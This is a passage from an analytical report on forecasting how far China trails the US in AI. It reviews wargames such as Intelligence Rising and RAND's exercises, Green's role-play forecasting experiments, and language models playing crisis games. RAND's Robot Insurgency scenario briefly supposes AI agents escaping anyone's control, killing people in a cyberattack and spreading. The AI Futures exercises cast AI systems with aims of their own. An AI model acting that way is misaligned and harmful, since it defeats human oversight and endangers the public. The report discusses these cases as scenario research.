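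Another remedy is to score forecasters on how well they predict one another's answers. The organiser can do this without waiting for the outcome. It rewards people who understand the other side's reasoning, but it also rewards a shared mistake. If ten experts all forecast a six-month lag and predict that the others will do the same, they get perfect marks even if the lag turns out to be 12 months.

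In the 2022 tournament, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. Those who were most accurate on the settled questions didn't lean consistently either way. An organiser who trusted the people best at predicting others' forecasts would therefore have favoured the optimists, even though accuracy on the settled questions gave no reason to do so.

Atanasov and colleagues propose using updating habits as an early sign of skill when few questions have settled. The size of a person's updates on one half of the questions had a correlation of 0.45 with their Brier scores on the other half, with larger updates going with worse scores. Past accuracy was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.75, but it isn't available until questions settle, while the updating habits of a panel's members become visible within months. Organisers would have to avoid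 telling forecasters what they were measuring, since anyone can imitate a careful forecaster by making small, regular updates.

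## How wargames of an AI race work

In a wargame of an AI race, players make decisions that no government has yet had to make, such as whether Beijing would merge its AI companies into a single project if Washington did so first. Each government would act on a guess about what the other was doing, which could be wrong. An expert panel can estimate how many chips China will have in 2028 by studying its factories and purchases, but it has much less evidence for estimating the lag between the two countries when that lag depends on such decisions.

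### One turn, from briefing to debrief

Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2018, has an unusually full published record. It started as free role-play, in which players chose their own roles and could attempt anything. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes that version and the first one with fixed rules. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers the later online version and presents lessons from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

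Players begin by taking roles. The first rule-based version had eight: the president and the defence chief of each country, and the chief executive and head of AI research at Alphabet (Google's parent company) and at the Chinese company Tencent. Players read a private briefing sheet on their organisation and character, which they needed because few people know what the head of an AI laboratory can do, though most have some idea of what an American president wants. The later version has four teams, usually of two or three people.

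The teams negotiate with one another, and then each decides how to spend its AI talent, a currency that in the later version represents researchers, data and computing power together. A team can put talent into research, which unlocks further research, or into products and weapons. It can also take two policy actions of any kind the players can describe, such as a tax, a treaty or a blockade. The limit of two forces teams to choose which problems get their attention. American teams often used one of their actions to try to win the next election.

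All four teams commit to their moves before learning what the others have chosen, and they can keep moves secret. Suppose the Chinese team announces a subsidy for chip factories and secretly tries to steal Alphabet's best model. In the same turn, Alphabet puts all its talent into building a more capable model and does nothing about security, while the American team writes rules on disinformation. Experts answering a questionnaire might have called each of these choices likely without noticing that together they make the theft more likely to succeed.

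The facilitator works out the results of all the moves together and privately tells the Chinese team whether it has the model. Alphabet may not discover the theft until several turns later. The facilitator then gives everyone a public account of the world about two years on, including new technologies and problems, and adjusts a global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10 and could drop to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Every second turn, dice decide an American election, with odds that depend on things like unemployment and foreign interference.

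In the debrief after the last turn, the facilitator reveals the hidden moves, and players say what surprised them and which rulings they disagreed with. This is especially useful to forecasters because players can explain their decisions. The list of moves shows that the Chinese team stole the model, but only the players can say whether they would still have done it if they had been three months behind instead of a year.

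### Who decides what a move achieves

Game designers can choose among several ways to settle whether the theft works. In free adjudication, an umpire decides from general knowledge. Military gamers call a separate group of umpires the white cell. Umpires can rule on any move, including one the designers didn't foresee, but their rulings are opinions. One free-form game, with three people playing the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a universal basic income and Chinese preparations for a small city on Mars. The facilitator decided how far technology had advanced and what the players' actions had led to, so the unemployment figure is about as reliable as the Mars outcome, even though it is more precise.

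In rule-based adjudication, the designers write down beforehand how to settle each kind of move. To settle an attempted theft, the facilitator might compare the two teams' scores for cyber power and roll dice. Rules make it easier to compare one run of the game with another, because the same move has the same chance of working each time. But no rulebook covers everything a government might do, and experienced players may start to exploit the rules instead of playing their roles.

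Model-based adjudication uses a calculation to decide the outcomes of players' moves. The compute-to-lag model could estimate how much training the Chinese team could skip by stealing a system, and would prevent that team from training a model on chips it doesn't have. It couldn't predict whether Congress would punish Alphabet for its poor security. If the calculation omits an important factor, such as distillation, the players can't discover that factor's effects by playing.

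Intelligence Rising mixes the first two methods, using rules for research and the facilitator's judgement for much of the rest. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge, facilitators differed somewhat in how they ruled on nationalisation and the safety of advanced AI, so two teams could make the same move and get different results.

Language models can now do some of the umpire's work. CIA's *Snow Globe* (2025) describes a system that runs open-ended games, responds to any move a player makes and introduces unexpected events. Organisers could use it to run far more games than officials have time for. However, this is still free adjudication, with a language model's assumptions replacing a facilitator's, and every game run with the same model would share those assumptions.

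### Where the designer's forecast enters

Players in an AI wargame have some influence over how fast AI advances, but the designer has usually decided most of it already.

A technology tree is a diagram showing which inventions a team needs before it can attempt others. The online version of Intelligence Rising has two branches, one for language and knowledge of the world and one for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and highest level is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams can only advance along these two branches, so they could not find a third route even if real progress came that way.

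The dice matter just as much. In the first rule-based version, a team rolled one die for each unit of talent it had put into a project. Suppose, with invented odds, that a team with three dice needs at least one six to reach the next level. Its chance in any turn is

1 − (5/6)³ ≈ 42%

so it will need 2.4 turns on average, or nearly five years. Four levels will take about 19 years. If the designer decides that a five is also good enough, the chance rises to 70% and the four levels take about 11 years. A small change on the rule sheet has brought the most advanced AI forward by nearly eight years, whatever the players do.

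The starting allocation of dice can determine the lag in the same way. If a team needs to roll a six to reach each level, it takes 1.5 turns per level on average with six dice and 2.4 with three. The weaker team therefore falls about 1.7 years further behind at every level. A finding that China usually finished several years behind would mostly reflect how the designer allocated the dice.

Designers may also set the pace of AI progress for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI advance faster than their own median forecasts because they wanted players to consider that progress might be quicker than they expected. A fast game also kept world politics recognisable. To the designers' chagrin, the accelerated pace turned out to be closer to reality than their forecasts. This is another case of AI forecasters underestimating progress, but it isn't evidence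 for gaming as a method, because the players' decisions didn't produce the pace.

The rules also include assumptions about how people behave. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they report that companies outran governments in most games. An American team that tries to nationalise a company may have to pass an extra check, which represents resistance in Congress or a lawsuit. The facilitators also list Chinese teams nationalising companies more easily as a recurring pattern. Both assumptions are sensible, but these results aren't evidence for them because the designers built them into the game.

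### What happened in 43 games

The results are more interesting where players were free to choose. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events in the game, and it often caught the victims unprepared near the end. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In about a third of the more recent games, China acted against Taiwan mainly to get chips, which led to the seizure of Taiwan's most important chip factories.

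Teams rarely agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, and when they did, at least one party usually cheated. No team that was ready to deploy the most advanced AI chose to wait because of safety worries, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a related pattern in which companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally.

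Turning these observations into probabilities is difficult. Three facilitators, all of whom had helped design the game, wrote down the lessons they remembered, then grouped them in a structured session. They had completed the standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They described the frequency of most findings with phrases like "quite a few games" or "a large minority", which are useful for deciding what to worry about, but readers can't tell from them how often a Chinese team attempted a theft when it had the chance.

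Who played China also matters. Organisers held 21 of the games for groups in Britain, seven for groups in the United States and eight entirely online, with the rest in Belgium, Sweden, France and Singapore. The facilitators noticed that players were more comfortable as Western leaders than as Chinese ones, and that even Americans had trouble switching between presidents of different parties. Players generally portrayed Beijing as at least as careful about AI safety as Washington. That may be right, but it mainly reflects how people in Europe and America imagine Chinese leaders, and players could easily have assumed that those leaders think as they do.

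The choice of companies soon became outdated. Games used Tencent or Baidu as the Chinese company, and start-ups appeared only as outside shocks. The Chinese models that later attracted the most attention came largely from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The team playing Tencent worked so closely with the Chinese government that the two often acted as one. Its behavior is little evidence of how a start-up like DeepSeek would respond if Beijing tried to take it over.

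Running the games made the facilitators more worried that an AI race could cause a war, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race if other countries kept their autonomy. They had watched dozens of imagined futures that they had helped to write. Unlike forecasters whose predictions are scored against real events, they could not learn from the games whether they were wrong about the real future.

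### RAND's games and the AI Futures exercise

RAND's Day After AGI exercises, which it runs on a platform called Infinite Potential, are much shorter. For two hours, 10 to 16 people act as the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads them through two turns of a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The participants need no preparation, so RAND can repeat a scenario with different groups.

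In Robot Insurgency, the committee first learns of a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted systems across the country. Nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, set a week later, the committee learns that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and are spreading. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report that in four runs participants' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for trouble around Taiwan if they blamed China, but to work with China at once to lock down networks if they thought the AI agents were acting alone. It would be hard to work with China while mobilising against it.

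The second turn is scripted, so the committee's first decision doesn't affect it. That makes the exercise closer to a guided discussion than to a wargame in the strict sense. Nobody plays China either. In the seven Societal Warfare games that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026, China's propaganda about AI and its later attacks on AI infrastructure were written into the scenario. These exercises can improve forecasts of how Washington would respond to Chinese progress, but not of what Beijing would choose to do.

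American decisions also affect the lag. In a scenario called Cyber Surprise, American intelligence finds that a new Chinese AI system is repairing weaknesses in Chinese networks so quickly that American spies are losing their access. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* reports that in six sessions many participants wanted to sabotage the system or use their remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the model. Sabotage would set China back, and theft could help the United States if China had the better system. Few chip-based forecasts include either possibility.

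Predd and colleagues report that players' beliefs about AI influenced their strategy in the Two Moonshots exercise. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, while those who worried more about the danger of AI to humanity leaned towards an understanding with Beijing, even if that meant giving up some of the American lead.

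Two other RAND games, Tsunami and Breakwater, deal more directly with relations between states. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how national leaders would handle the development of AGI and its introduction into their societies, amid economic, military and cultural pressures. Breakwater addresses a narrower problem that is closer to what a lag forecaster needs. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the team designed it to explore when one competitor would use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other's AI programme, and how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the willingness to take that risk.

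The AI Futures Project held about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing its AI 2027 scenario. Participants play governments, companies and the AI systems themselves, which may have aims of their own. The group used the exercises to help write the scenario, so a later exercise that unfolds much like AI 2027 is weak confirmation of it, since the same people's expectations went into both.

| Game | Players and plays | How AI progress is set | What organisers recorded or observed |
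|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Usually 8–12 people as two governments and two companies; 43 games from 2020 to 2024 | Technology tree, dice and the teams' spending on research | Facilitators' notes and memories; frequent theft, attacks by the side that was behind, broken agreements |
| Day After AGI | 10–16 people as American officials; 23 runs of the four scenarios described here | The scenario fixes it | Notes on the issues, capabilities and plans that players raised; advice depended on who was to blame and on the value of being first |
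| Tsunami | Focuses on the decisions of national leaders | AGI arrives amid economic, military and cultural pressures | Lessons about how states might behave and how to design such games |
| Breakwater | Focuses on competitors in the US–China race; early plays by April 2026 | Beliefs about the pace are part of what the game studies | First observations and hypotheses about attacks on a rival's AI programme |
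| AI Futures exercise | People as governments, companies and AI systems; about 25 before AI 2027 | The organisers' own expectations | Material for the AI 2027 scenario |

Most of these games are meant mainly to educate players or help governments prepare, rather than to predict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call theirs primarily educational, and want players to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. RAND wants to find out which capabilities and plans officials would lack in a crisis, so that the government can prepare them. Girven, writing for the RAND centre that runs the Day After series, describes preparedness as a discipline people have to practise beforehand. Avin and colleagues claim that role-play can forecast well, but the evidence they cite comes from other subjects.

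A good training game may be a poor source of probabilities, because trainers want every turn to present a problem, while forecasters need to know how often governments would do nothing. According to War on the Rocks, players in wargames have a strong and unrealistic bias towards action. They have given up their time to take part, so they will probably act even when a real leader would wait.

### From a player's choice to a forecast of the lag

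A game can improve a forecast of the lag by improving estimates of how likely certain decisions are. A compute model can calculate the effect of each decision but takes the decision itself as given. If China combined its laboratories, for example, a larger share of its chips could go into a single training run. In the earlier example of a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips, doubling that share cut the lag from 10.2 months to 7.1. Retaliation could destroy some of the chips, and a theft could shorten the lag at once, as it does in AI 2027. If American companies paused for six months and Chinese ones didn't, China would need six months less to reach the American level.

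Suppose a panel is forecasting the lag two years from now. Its compute model gives eight months if China doesn't steal a leading American model, and two months if it steals one shortly before the forecast date. The experts think there is a 20% chance that China will make a serious attempt and a 50% chance that the attempt will succeed. The chance of a successful theft is therefore 10%, and the expected lag is

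0.90 × 8 + 0.10 × 2 = 7.4 months

The organisers now run eight games, and the Chinese team attempts a theft in six of them. In the debriefs, the players say they saw no other way to catch up after the United States tightened its export controls. They also thought Washington would find it hard to prove who was responsible. The panel hadn't given much weight to either reason.

When six of the eight games include an attempt, the panel raises its estimate of the chance of one from 20% to 50%. Raising it to 75% wouldn't be justified. Even if the games were independent samples of what Beijing would do, six attempts out of eight would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 97%. The games are weaker evidence than that, because the players weren't Chinese leaders, would face no consequences if they were caught, and were biased towards action.

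It leaves the chance of success at 50%. In the games, the outcome of each theft depended on odds that the designer had chosen, so the number of successful thefts adds no evidence about the security of American laboratories. The chance of a successful theft is now 25%, and the expected lag is

0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5 months

The forecast has fallen by 0.9 months, the change in probability (0.15) multiplied by the difference between the two lags (six months). The same calculation is a quick way to decide whether a game is worth running. If merging China's laboratories would shorten the lag by three months, and a game seems unlikely to change the probability of a merger by more than 15 percentage points, the forecast will move by two weeks at most, and the officials' time would probably be better spent on another branch.

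The chance that China will be only two months behind has risen from one in ten to one in four. Officials would care about this change most, but the expected lag doesn't show it. Eight months is still the most likely outcome, and the median hasn't changed.

Play can also suggest branches that the panel left out. Suppose that in some of the games the American team discovers the theft and sabotages Chinese data centres. The panel decides that this would follow 40% of successful thefts and would lengthen the lag by three months, by slowing whatever China built next:

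| Branch | Probability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| No successful theft | 75% | 8 months |
| Theft without sabotage | 15% | 2 months |
| Theft followed by sabotage | 10% | 5 months |
| **Expected lag** | | **6.8 months** |

The extra branch adds only 0.3 months, but it may change the probabilities of the branches above it. If Chinese leaders expected sabotage, some would decide against the theft. Players can take this threat into account, which a fixed 25% in a spreadsheet doesn't allow. Before the Chinese team moves, the organisers could ask what it expects the Americans to do if they discover the theft.

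A government that thinks its rival is a year from AGI may take risks that it would reject if it thought the rival was ten years away. Breakwater's designers had this in mind when they asked about beliefs. The pace of progress affects the probability of an attack, and an attack would in turn change that pace. A team that plays only a version of the game with fast progress could get a probability of attack that doesn't fit its forecast for slow progress.

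Organisers could address this by playing the game at both speeds, but most cannot run enough games to measure the difference reliably. For example, players might attack in five of eight fast games and two of eight slow ones. A difference at least that large would appear by chance about three times in ten even if speed had no effect. The organisers would learn more from the reasons players gave in those 16 games than from the number of attacks. If players in the fast games kept saying they had to act before it was too late, and those in the slow games never did, the panel would have reason to use a separate probability for each speed, though it would still have to judge their exact values.

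## Whether wargames and role-play predict what rivals do

Players' repeated choice of theft justifies a higher forecast only if people playing a role tend to choose what the real decision-makers would. Researchers have checked this for conflicts whose outcomes they already knew, but nobody can check it for an AI race that is still going on.

### Green's disguised conflicts

Kesten Green, a New Zealand researcher, ran the most direct tests. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), he gave people descriptions of six real conflicts, usually with the names changed, and asked them to pick the most likely decision from a list. Some used their own judgement, while others were experts in game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose.

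A third set of people acted out the conflict. Each person received one role, read the description and joined a group with one person in every role. The groups negotiated, typically for 30 to 90 minutes, until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Each group's decision counted as one forecast.

The unaided judges were right in 28% of their 207 forecasts, hardly better than the 27% expected from guessing. The 21 game theorists were right in 37% of their 99 forecasts, and the role-players in 64% of their 158. These percentages are averages across the six conflicts. Much of the data on role-play and unaided judgement came from earlier experiments by J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the University of Pennsylvania.

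In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast, and dropped one in which the two sides never met. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| What people had to predict | Guessing | Unaided novices | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
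| How the Dutch government would respond to artists' demands for financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Whether American football players would strike, and for how long | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Whether supermarkets would agree to sell a manufacturer's appliances | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Whether a telephone company would buy a reluctant competitor, and on whose terms | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Whether a steelmaker would build one new plant, two or none | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
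| How an employee and her manager would settle a dispute over her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Whether Iraq would attack Syria over the water of the Euphrates in 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| How nurses and a hospital's management would settle a pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

The role-playing groups' most common answer was right for seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was right for three. This differed from what 77 academics, students and practitioners had expected when Green asked them how accurate each group would be. Their median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-players.

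Green thinks role-play works because it is more realistic than reasoning alone. In a role-play, other people supply the reactions, so no one has to imagine how the nurses would react to an offer, how the managers would react to that, and so on.

The Iraqi–Syrian dispute is the only one of the eight between governments, which makes it the most like a contest between the United States and China. Students playing the two sides reached the real outcome in nine of ten groups, which suggests that players don't have to resemble the leaders they portray. Game theorists also predicted this outcome in six of their eight forecasts, so role-play's lead over them could be due to chance.

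### Eight conflicts, chosen by the experimenters

Eight conflicts is a small sample, and running more groups on each one doesn't make it larger. But the role-players beat the game theorists on all eight. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of that happening by chance would be (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%.

In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) tested whether a single conflict was responsible for the first set of results. When he left out one conflict at a time, role-players' accuracy stayed between 56% and 69% and game theorists' between 22% and 33%. But he had already removed a case about a drug company's board, the only one where game theorists had been more accurate than role-players (84% against 76%). Removing it lowered the game theorists' average from 37% to 28%. His reason was sound, since nobody in that role-play represented the other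 side and he had already written that the method suited conflicts where people interact, but he excluded the case after seeing the results.

Armstrong was also far from a neutral referee. He had run many of the original experiments, and he had told Green, with the journal editor's permission, that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. Armstrong disclosed this and asked for someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work.

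The choice of conflicts is a more serious problem. Researchers may pick conflicts with surprising endings because those make better stories, but they also make unaided judgement look bad. Only 5% of the unaided forecasts about the Dutch artists were right, below the 17% expected from guessing. Armstrong and Green both replied that role-play reduced errors by about the same proportion in easy conflicts as in hard ones.

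That reply doesn't show how hard ordinary conflicts are to forecast. Across the eight conflicts, role-play cut the error rate by 45%, from 69% to 38%. The same proportional cut would raise the accuracy of someone who is already right 90% of the time only to 94.5%. The Canadian intelligence analysts, whose forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, would have had little to gain on their usual questions. Role-play is worth running mainly when officials have reason to think their own judgement is poor.

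The multiple-choice format made the task easier than real forecasting. Green compiled or inherited most of the lists of options after the conflicts were over, so they were certain to include something close to the actual decision. An organiser forecasting Beijing's response to new export controls has no such list. To allow for near misses, Green had five people rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10. Role-players' choices averaged 6.6, game theorists' 4.3 and random choices 4.1. The role-players' advantage therefore doesn't depend on strict marking, but the ratings don't measure how well they would do if the right answer were missing.

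The experiments also may not have tested game theory at all. In the first study, the experts spent about 40 minutes on each conflict on average, and Green found no evidence that they built formal models. Their years of experience made no difference to their accuracy. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) maintained that none of his commentators' concerns threatened the conclusion that role-play was preferable. That seems right for an organiser choosing between running a role-play and emailing some experts, but a carefully built model might do better than either.

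### Asking experts for analogies

Knowing about conflicts doesn't seem to be enough to help people much in predicting what the parties will do. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices for eight conflicts and found that neither group did much better than guessing.

Experts did better when they had to follow a set procedure for using their knowledge. In the structured analogies method, each expert lists similar past situations, notes how each resembles and differs from the present one, and rates how similar it is overall. The expert also identifies which of the possible decisions corresponds to each past outcome. The organiser then takes the decision corresponding to the most similar situation's outcome as that expert's forecast.

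Suppose the question is whether Beijing will take over a leading AI company. An expert might list Beijing's treatment of the payments company Ant Group and its merger of two state-owned train makers, and rate them seven and three out of ten for similarity. Ant is the closer match. Beijing halted Ant's share sale in 2020 and forced it to restructure but left it in business as a private company, so the organiser would record a forecast of tighter control without a takeover.

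Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, found that experts' forecasts were right 46% of the time when they used structured analogies, compared with 32% when they were unaided. Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. That is almost as good as role-play, and the organiser doesn't have to assemble any groups. But these experts may have been better forecasters anyway, or analogies may come to mind more readily for easier conflicts. Few people outside China have direct experience of how its leaders handle a strategic industry.

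Experts using analogies did no better when they worked together, so it is less likely that role-play did well simply because several people produced each forecast.

### What one play can show

Green's role-players were accurate partly because he ran each conflict many times. In the telephone takeover, only four of ten groups reached the real outcome. That was still the most common result, so an organiser who ran all ten would have made the right forecast, but one who ran a single group would have had a 60% chance of getting it wrong.

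A single wargame is one draw from an unknown distribution, made up of all the ways the same scenario and rules could turn out with the same sort of players. A different person in one chair, or a different roll of the dice, could have ended it another way. Suppose an organiser runs a game six times and the Chinese team blockades Taiwan in three. The obvious estimate is 50%, but much lower and higher rates could easily produce the same result. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing at least three blockades in six plays is

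20*p*³(1 − *p*)³ + 15*p*⁴(1 − *p*)² + 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*) + *p*⁶

This falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 12%, which is the lower end of the 95% interval. By symmetry, the upper end is 88%. The next table gives the interval for other results:

| Result | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 0 of 6 | 0% to 46% |
| 3 of 6 | 12% to 88% |
| 30 of 60 | 37% to 63% |
| 300 of 600 | 46% to 54% |

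The second row matters as much as the third. If no team blockades Taiwan in six plays, officials may conclude that a blockade is unlikely, but six plays are too few to rule out that players would choose one nearly half the time.

Repeating a wargame narrows the confidence interval only for what players do in that game. If players choose a blockade half the time but Chinese leaders would do so a fifth of the time, 600 plays will give a precise estimate close to one half.

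### Repeating a game under different conditions

In experimental wargaming, organisers run the same game with many groups, randomly vary part of the scenario, and compare the groups' decisions. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, for example, varied whether the aircraft an enemy shot down was piloted or a drone, and found that players retaliated less when it was a drone. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran a nuclear crisis game with 580 players, varying whether a team could hack the enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own was vulnerable. Vulnerable teams didn't rush to use nuclear weapons, but teams that could hack the enemy tended to plan more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces.

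Comparing two versions of a game is less sensitive to the players' habits than counting attacks in one version. If players' taste for action adds 20 percentage points to the rate of attack in both versions, the difference between the two rates is still correct. An organiser could compare games with looser and tighter export controls to study how the controls affect a Chinese team's willingness to steal a model. The method fails if the players' habits change between versions, for instance if players find tight controls more provoking than Chinese leaders would.

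An organiser would also need many players, because an 80% chance of detecting a rise in thefts from 30% to 50% requires about 93 plays under each condition. League and Dawson (2026) report in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed had too few control runs and no proper test of statistical significance.

Organisers could recruit players more easily if students could stand in for officials, and Green's experiments give a little evidence on whether they can. In the nurses' dispute, two groups included working negotiators, managers and mediators. Neither reached an agreement in an hour and a half, though both then correctly predicted the real settlement. Student groups got it right in 16 of 20 plays. In the steelmaker's case, Green gave some key roles to students who were natural leaders or good with numbers. Five of those eight groups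 were right, against five of the other nine. Expertise made no visible difference, but the samples were too small to rule out a large one. The results also may not carry over to a decision to blockade Taiwan, which is less familiar to students than a pay dispute.

### Language models as players

Language models can play a wargame hundreds of times in an afternoon, which would give researchers enough games to study if the models played as people do. To test whether they do, researchers had 214 national security experts play advisers to an American president during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The players first decided how a crew should use a new AI weapon, with the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training varying between groups. They then learned that the president had ordered fully automatic fire and that a misfire had caused Chinese casualties, and recommended what to do next.

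The models' answers broadly agreed with the experts' but differed significantly on particular actions, and some models were more aggressive. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the models chose. This suggests that a model told to play a particular Chinese leader may not act like that leader.

Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, got a different result with Snow Globe, the system that lets models play without a menu of moves. They simulated a dispute between two invented countries 20 times for each pairing of leaders. Armed conflict broke out once when both leaders were doves, four times when one was a hawk, and 14 times when both were hawks. But Hogan and Brennen had instructed the hawks to pursue their goals "even if it requires starting a war", so the results partly reflect that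 instruction. They caution against putting much trust in the raw probabilities.

The wording of a prompt can also affect events in the game beyond the players' own moves. Hogan and Brennen added the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" so that the model acting as umpire would produce events no player had planned, such as riots. A forecast based on how often such events occurred would therefore depend on that instruction.

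In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading AI models play nuclear crises against one another. Panda and Reddie (2026) report in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of his games. They suspect the cause is the models' training texts, which contain far more theories of threats and deterrence than accounts of backing down. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and the models learn from those statements.

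League and Dawson offer another explanation. In their game, two nuclear-armed countries had a border dispute, and the models playing them avoided war, even when one country, Red, received extra tactical weapons. The models started using nuclear weapons only when the organisers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times, and unlike in Payne's game, players set their own goals and could make any move they liked. They propose running a few hundred games with one fixed version of a model, varying the goals and the freedom to choose moves separately to find the effect of each.

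If the training texts explain the outcome, an organiser needs a different model. If the goals explain it, the organiser can switch the outcome between war and peace by editing one line, and would need independent evidence of Beijing's actual goals before drawing any conclusion from the exercise.

Models may also repeat history instead of reacting to the game. In Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model playing an AI race could similarly reproduce AI 2027 or another published scenario, and an organiser might mistake this for independent support for that scenario. League and Dawson also cite research showing that when a country tightly controls its press, models prompted in its language give answers friendlier to its government. Asking a model in Chinese to play Beijing could therefore make it sound more authentic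 while bringing its answers closer to the official line.

Repeating the game doesn't remove these biases. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak repeatedly with the butcher's thumb on the scale. A thousand runs show how one model's behaviour varies under one set of instructions. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide evidence about models but little about how people would behave.

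Some organisers have tried to build the rival's character into the model. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI-run Russian team in an Arctic crisis. The designers gave the system weights for Russia's priorities, institutions and limits on escalation, and wanted to know whether the team would behave credibly. Credible play would make the game better practice, but experienced officers could find a team convincing because it behaves as they already expect Russia to, and it would then repeat any mistakes in their expectations.

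### Surprise and vividness

The best reason to run a game is to find moves that nobody had thought to list. Green quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1961 that straightforward analysis cannot map all the routes a conflict might take, and that role-play can produce some of them. When New Zealand split up its state electricity company in 1999, managers at a competitor, Contact Energy, acted out how the new companies would behave. The result was so unlike what they expected that they ignored it. One of them later told Green that events had matched the exercise, at some cost to the company. People remember such stories because the game was right, so the stories don't show how often games mislead.

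A game can be useful even when its most common outcome is wrong. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties in which unaided judges gave a 12% chance that the contract would be cancelled. In role-plays, negotiations broke down 42% of the time. Most groups reached a deal, but the real contract was cancelled. Treated as probabilities, the two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.77 and 0.34 (lower is better), and the 42% forecast would have given both sides more reason to prepare for a cancellation.

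Playing through a neglected possibility can make players take it seriously, but it can also make them overrate it. Psychologists have found that imagining an event can make people think it more likely. In one experiment, people who pictured Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 American election then gave him a better chance than did people who pictured Gerald Ford winning. A player who spends a day as a Chinese official planning a theft imagines the event much more intensively than the people in that experiment did.

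Officials may also give one dramatic game too much weight. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a nuclear exchange, shocked its participants and contributed to a change in American policy. The new policy may well have been wiser, but a single game couldn't show how likely nuclear war was. In more recent crisis simulations, reported in CSIS's *The Coming Storm*, most participants felt pulled towards escalation even though they expected to gain little from it. Players who have felt that pull will probably expect real leaders to feel it too.

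### Scoring forecasts before and after a game

An organiser could test directly whether AI wargames improve forecasts by recording players' probabilities before and after a game and scoring both sets once the outcomes are known. The published accounts of Intelligence Rising and of RAND's Day After AGI exercises contain no such scores. Green's results are therefore the closest substitute, but they concern ordinary disputes in which both sides' aims were fairly well known.

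A fair test would need a comparison group, because people's forecasts may improve just from thinking about China for a day. The organisers could ask 60 experts for probabilities on 30 questions that will be settled within a year, such as whether Beijing will restrict exports of a certain mineral or merge two AI companies. They would then randomly assign half the experts to play in several separate games, and have the other half spend the same time reading and discussing the evidence. Everyone would forecast again that evening.

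About half of the questions should be about moves that are likely to come up in play, and the rest should not. If the players raise their probabilities for the moves they saw, but those moves then happen no more often than non-players expected, the games have made the players more confident and less accurate.

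## A test case: when China will build its own lithography machines

A lithography machine prints circuits on a silicon wafer by projecting light through a patterned mask. Immersion DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and a layer of water between the lens and the wafer sharpens the pattern. EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres and print much smaller circuits, but they need a vacuum and special mirrors because even air absorbs that light. With immersion DUV, a factory can make chips of the 7-nanometre generation by exposing the finest layers several times. Making more advanced chips without EUV is slow and expensive. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which has EUV, has reached the 2-nanometre generation. China can't buy EUV machines, and the Dutch government decides which immersion machines ASML may sell there. Until Chinese companies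 can build their own machines, foreign governments can limit how many AI chips China makes and how good they are.

Several groups have used different methods to forecast when China will build its own lithography machines. One of their deadlines has passed, and news from China in July 2026 is relevant to most of the other forecasts.

### RAND's workshop and its crowd

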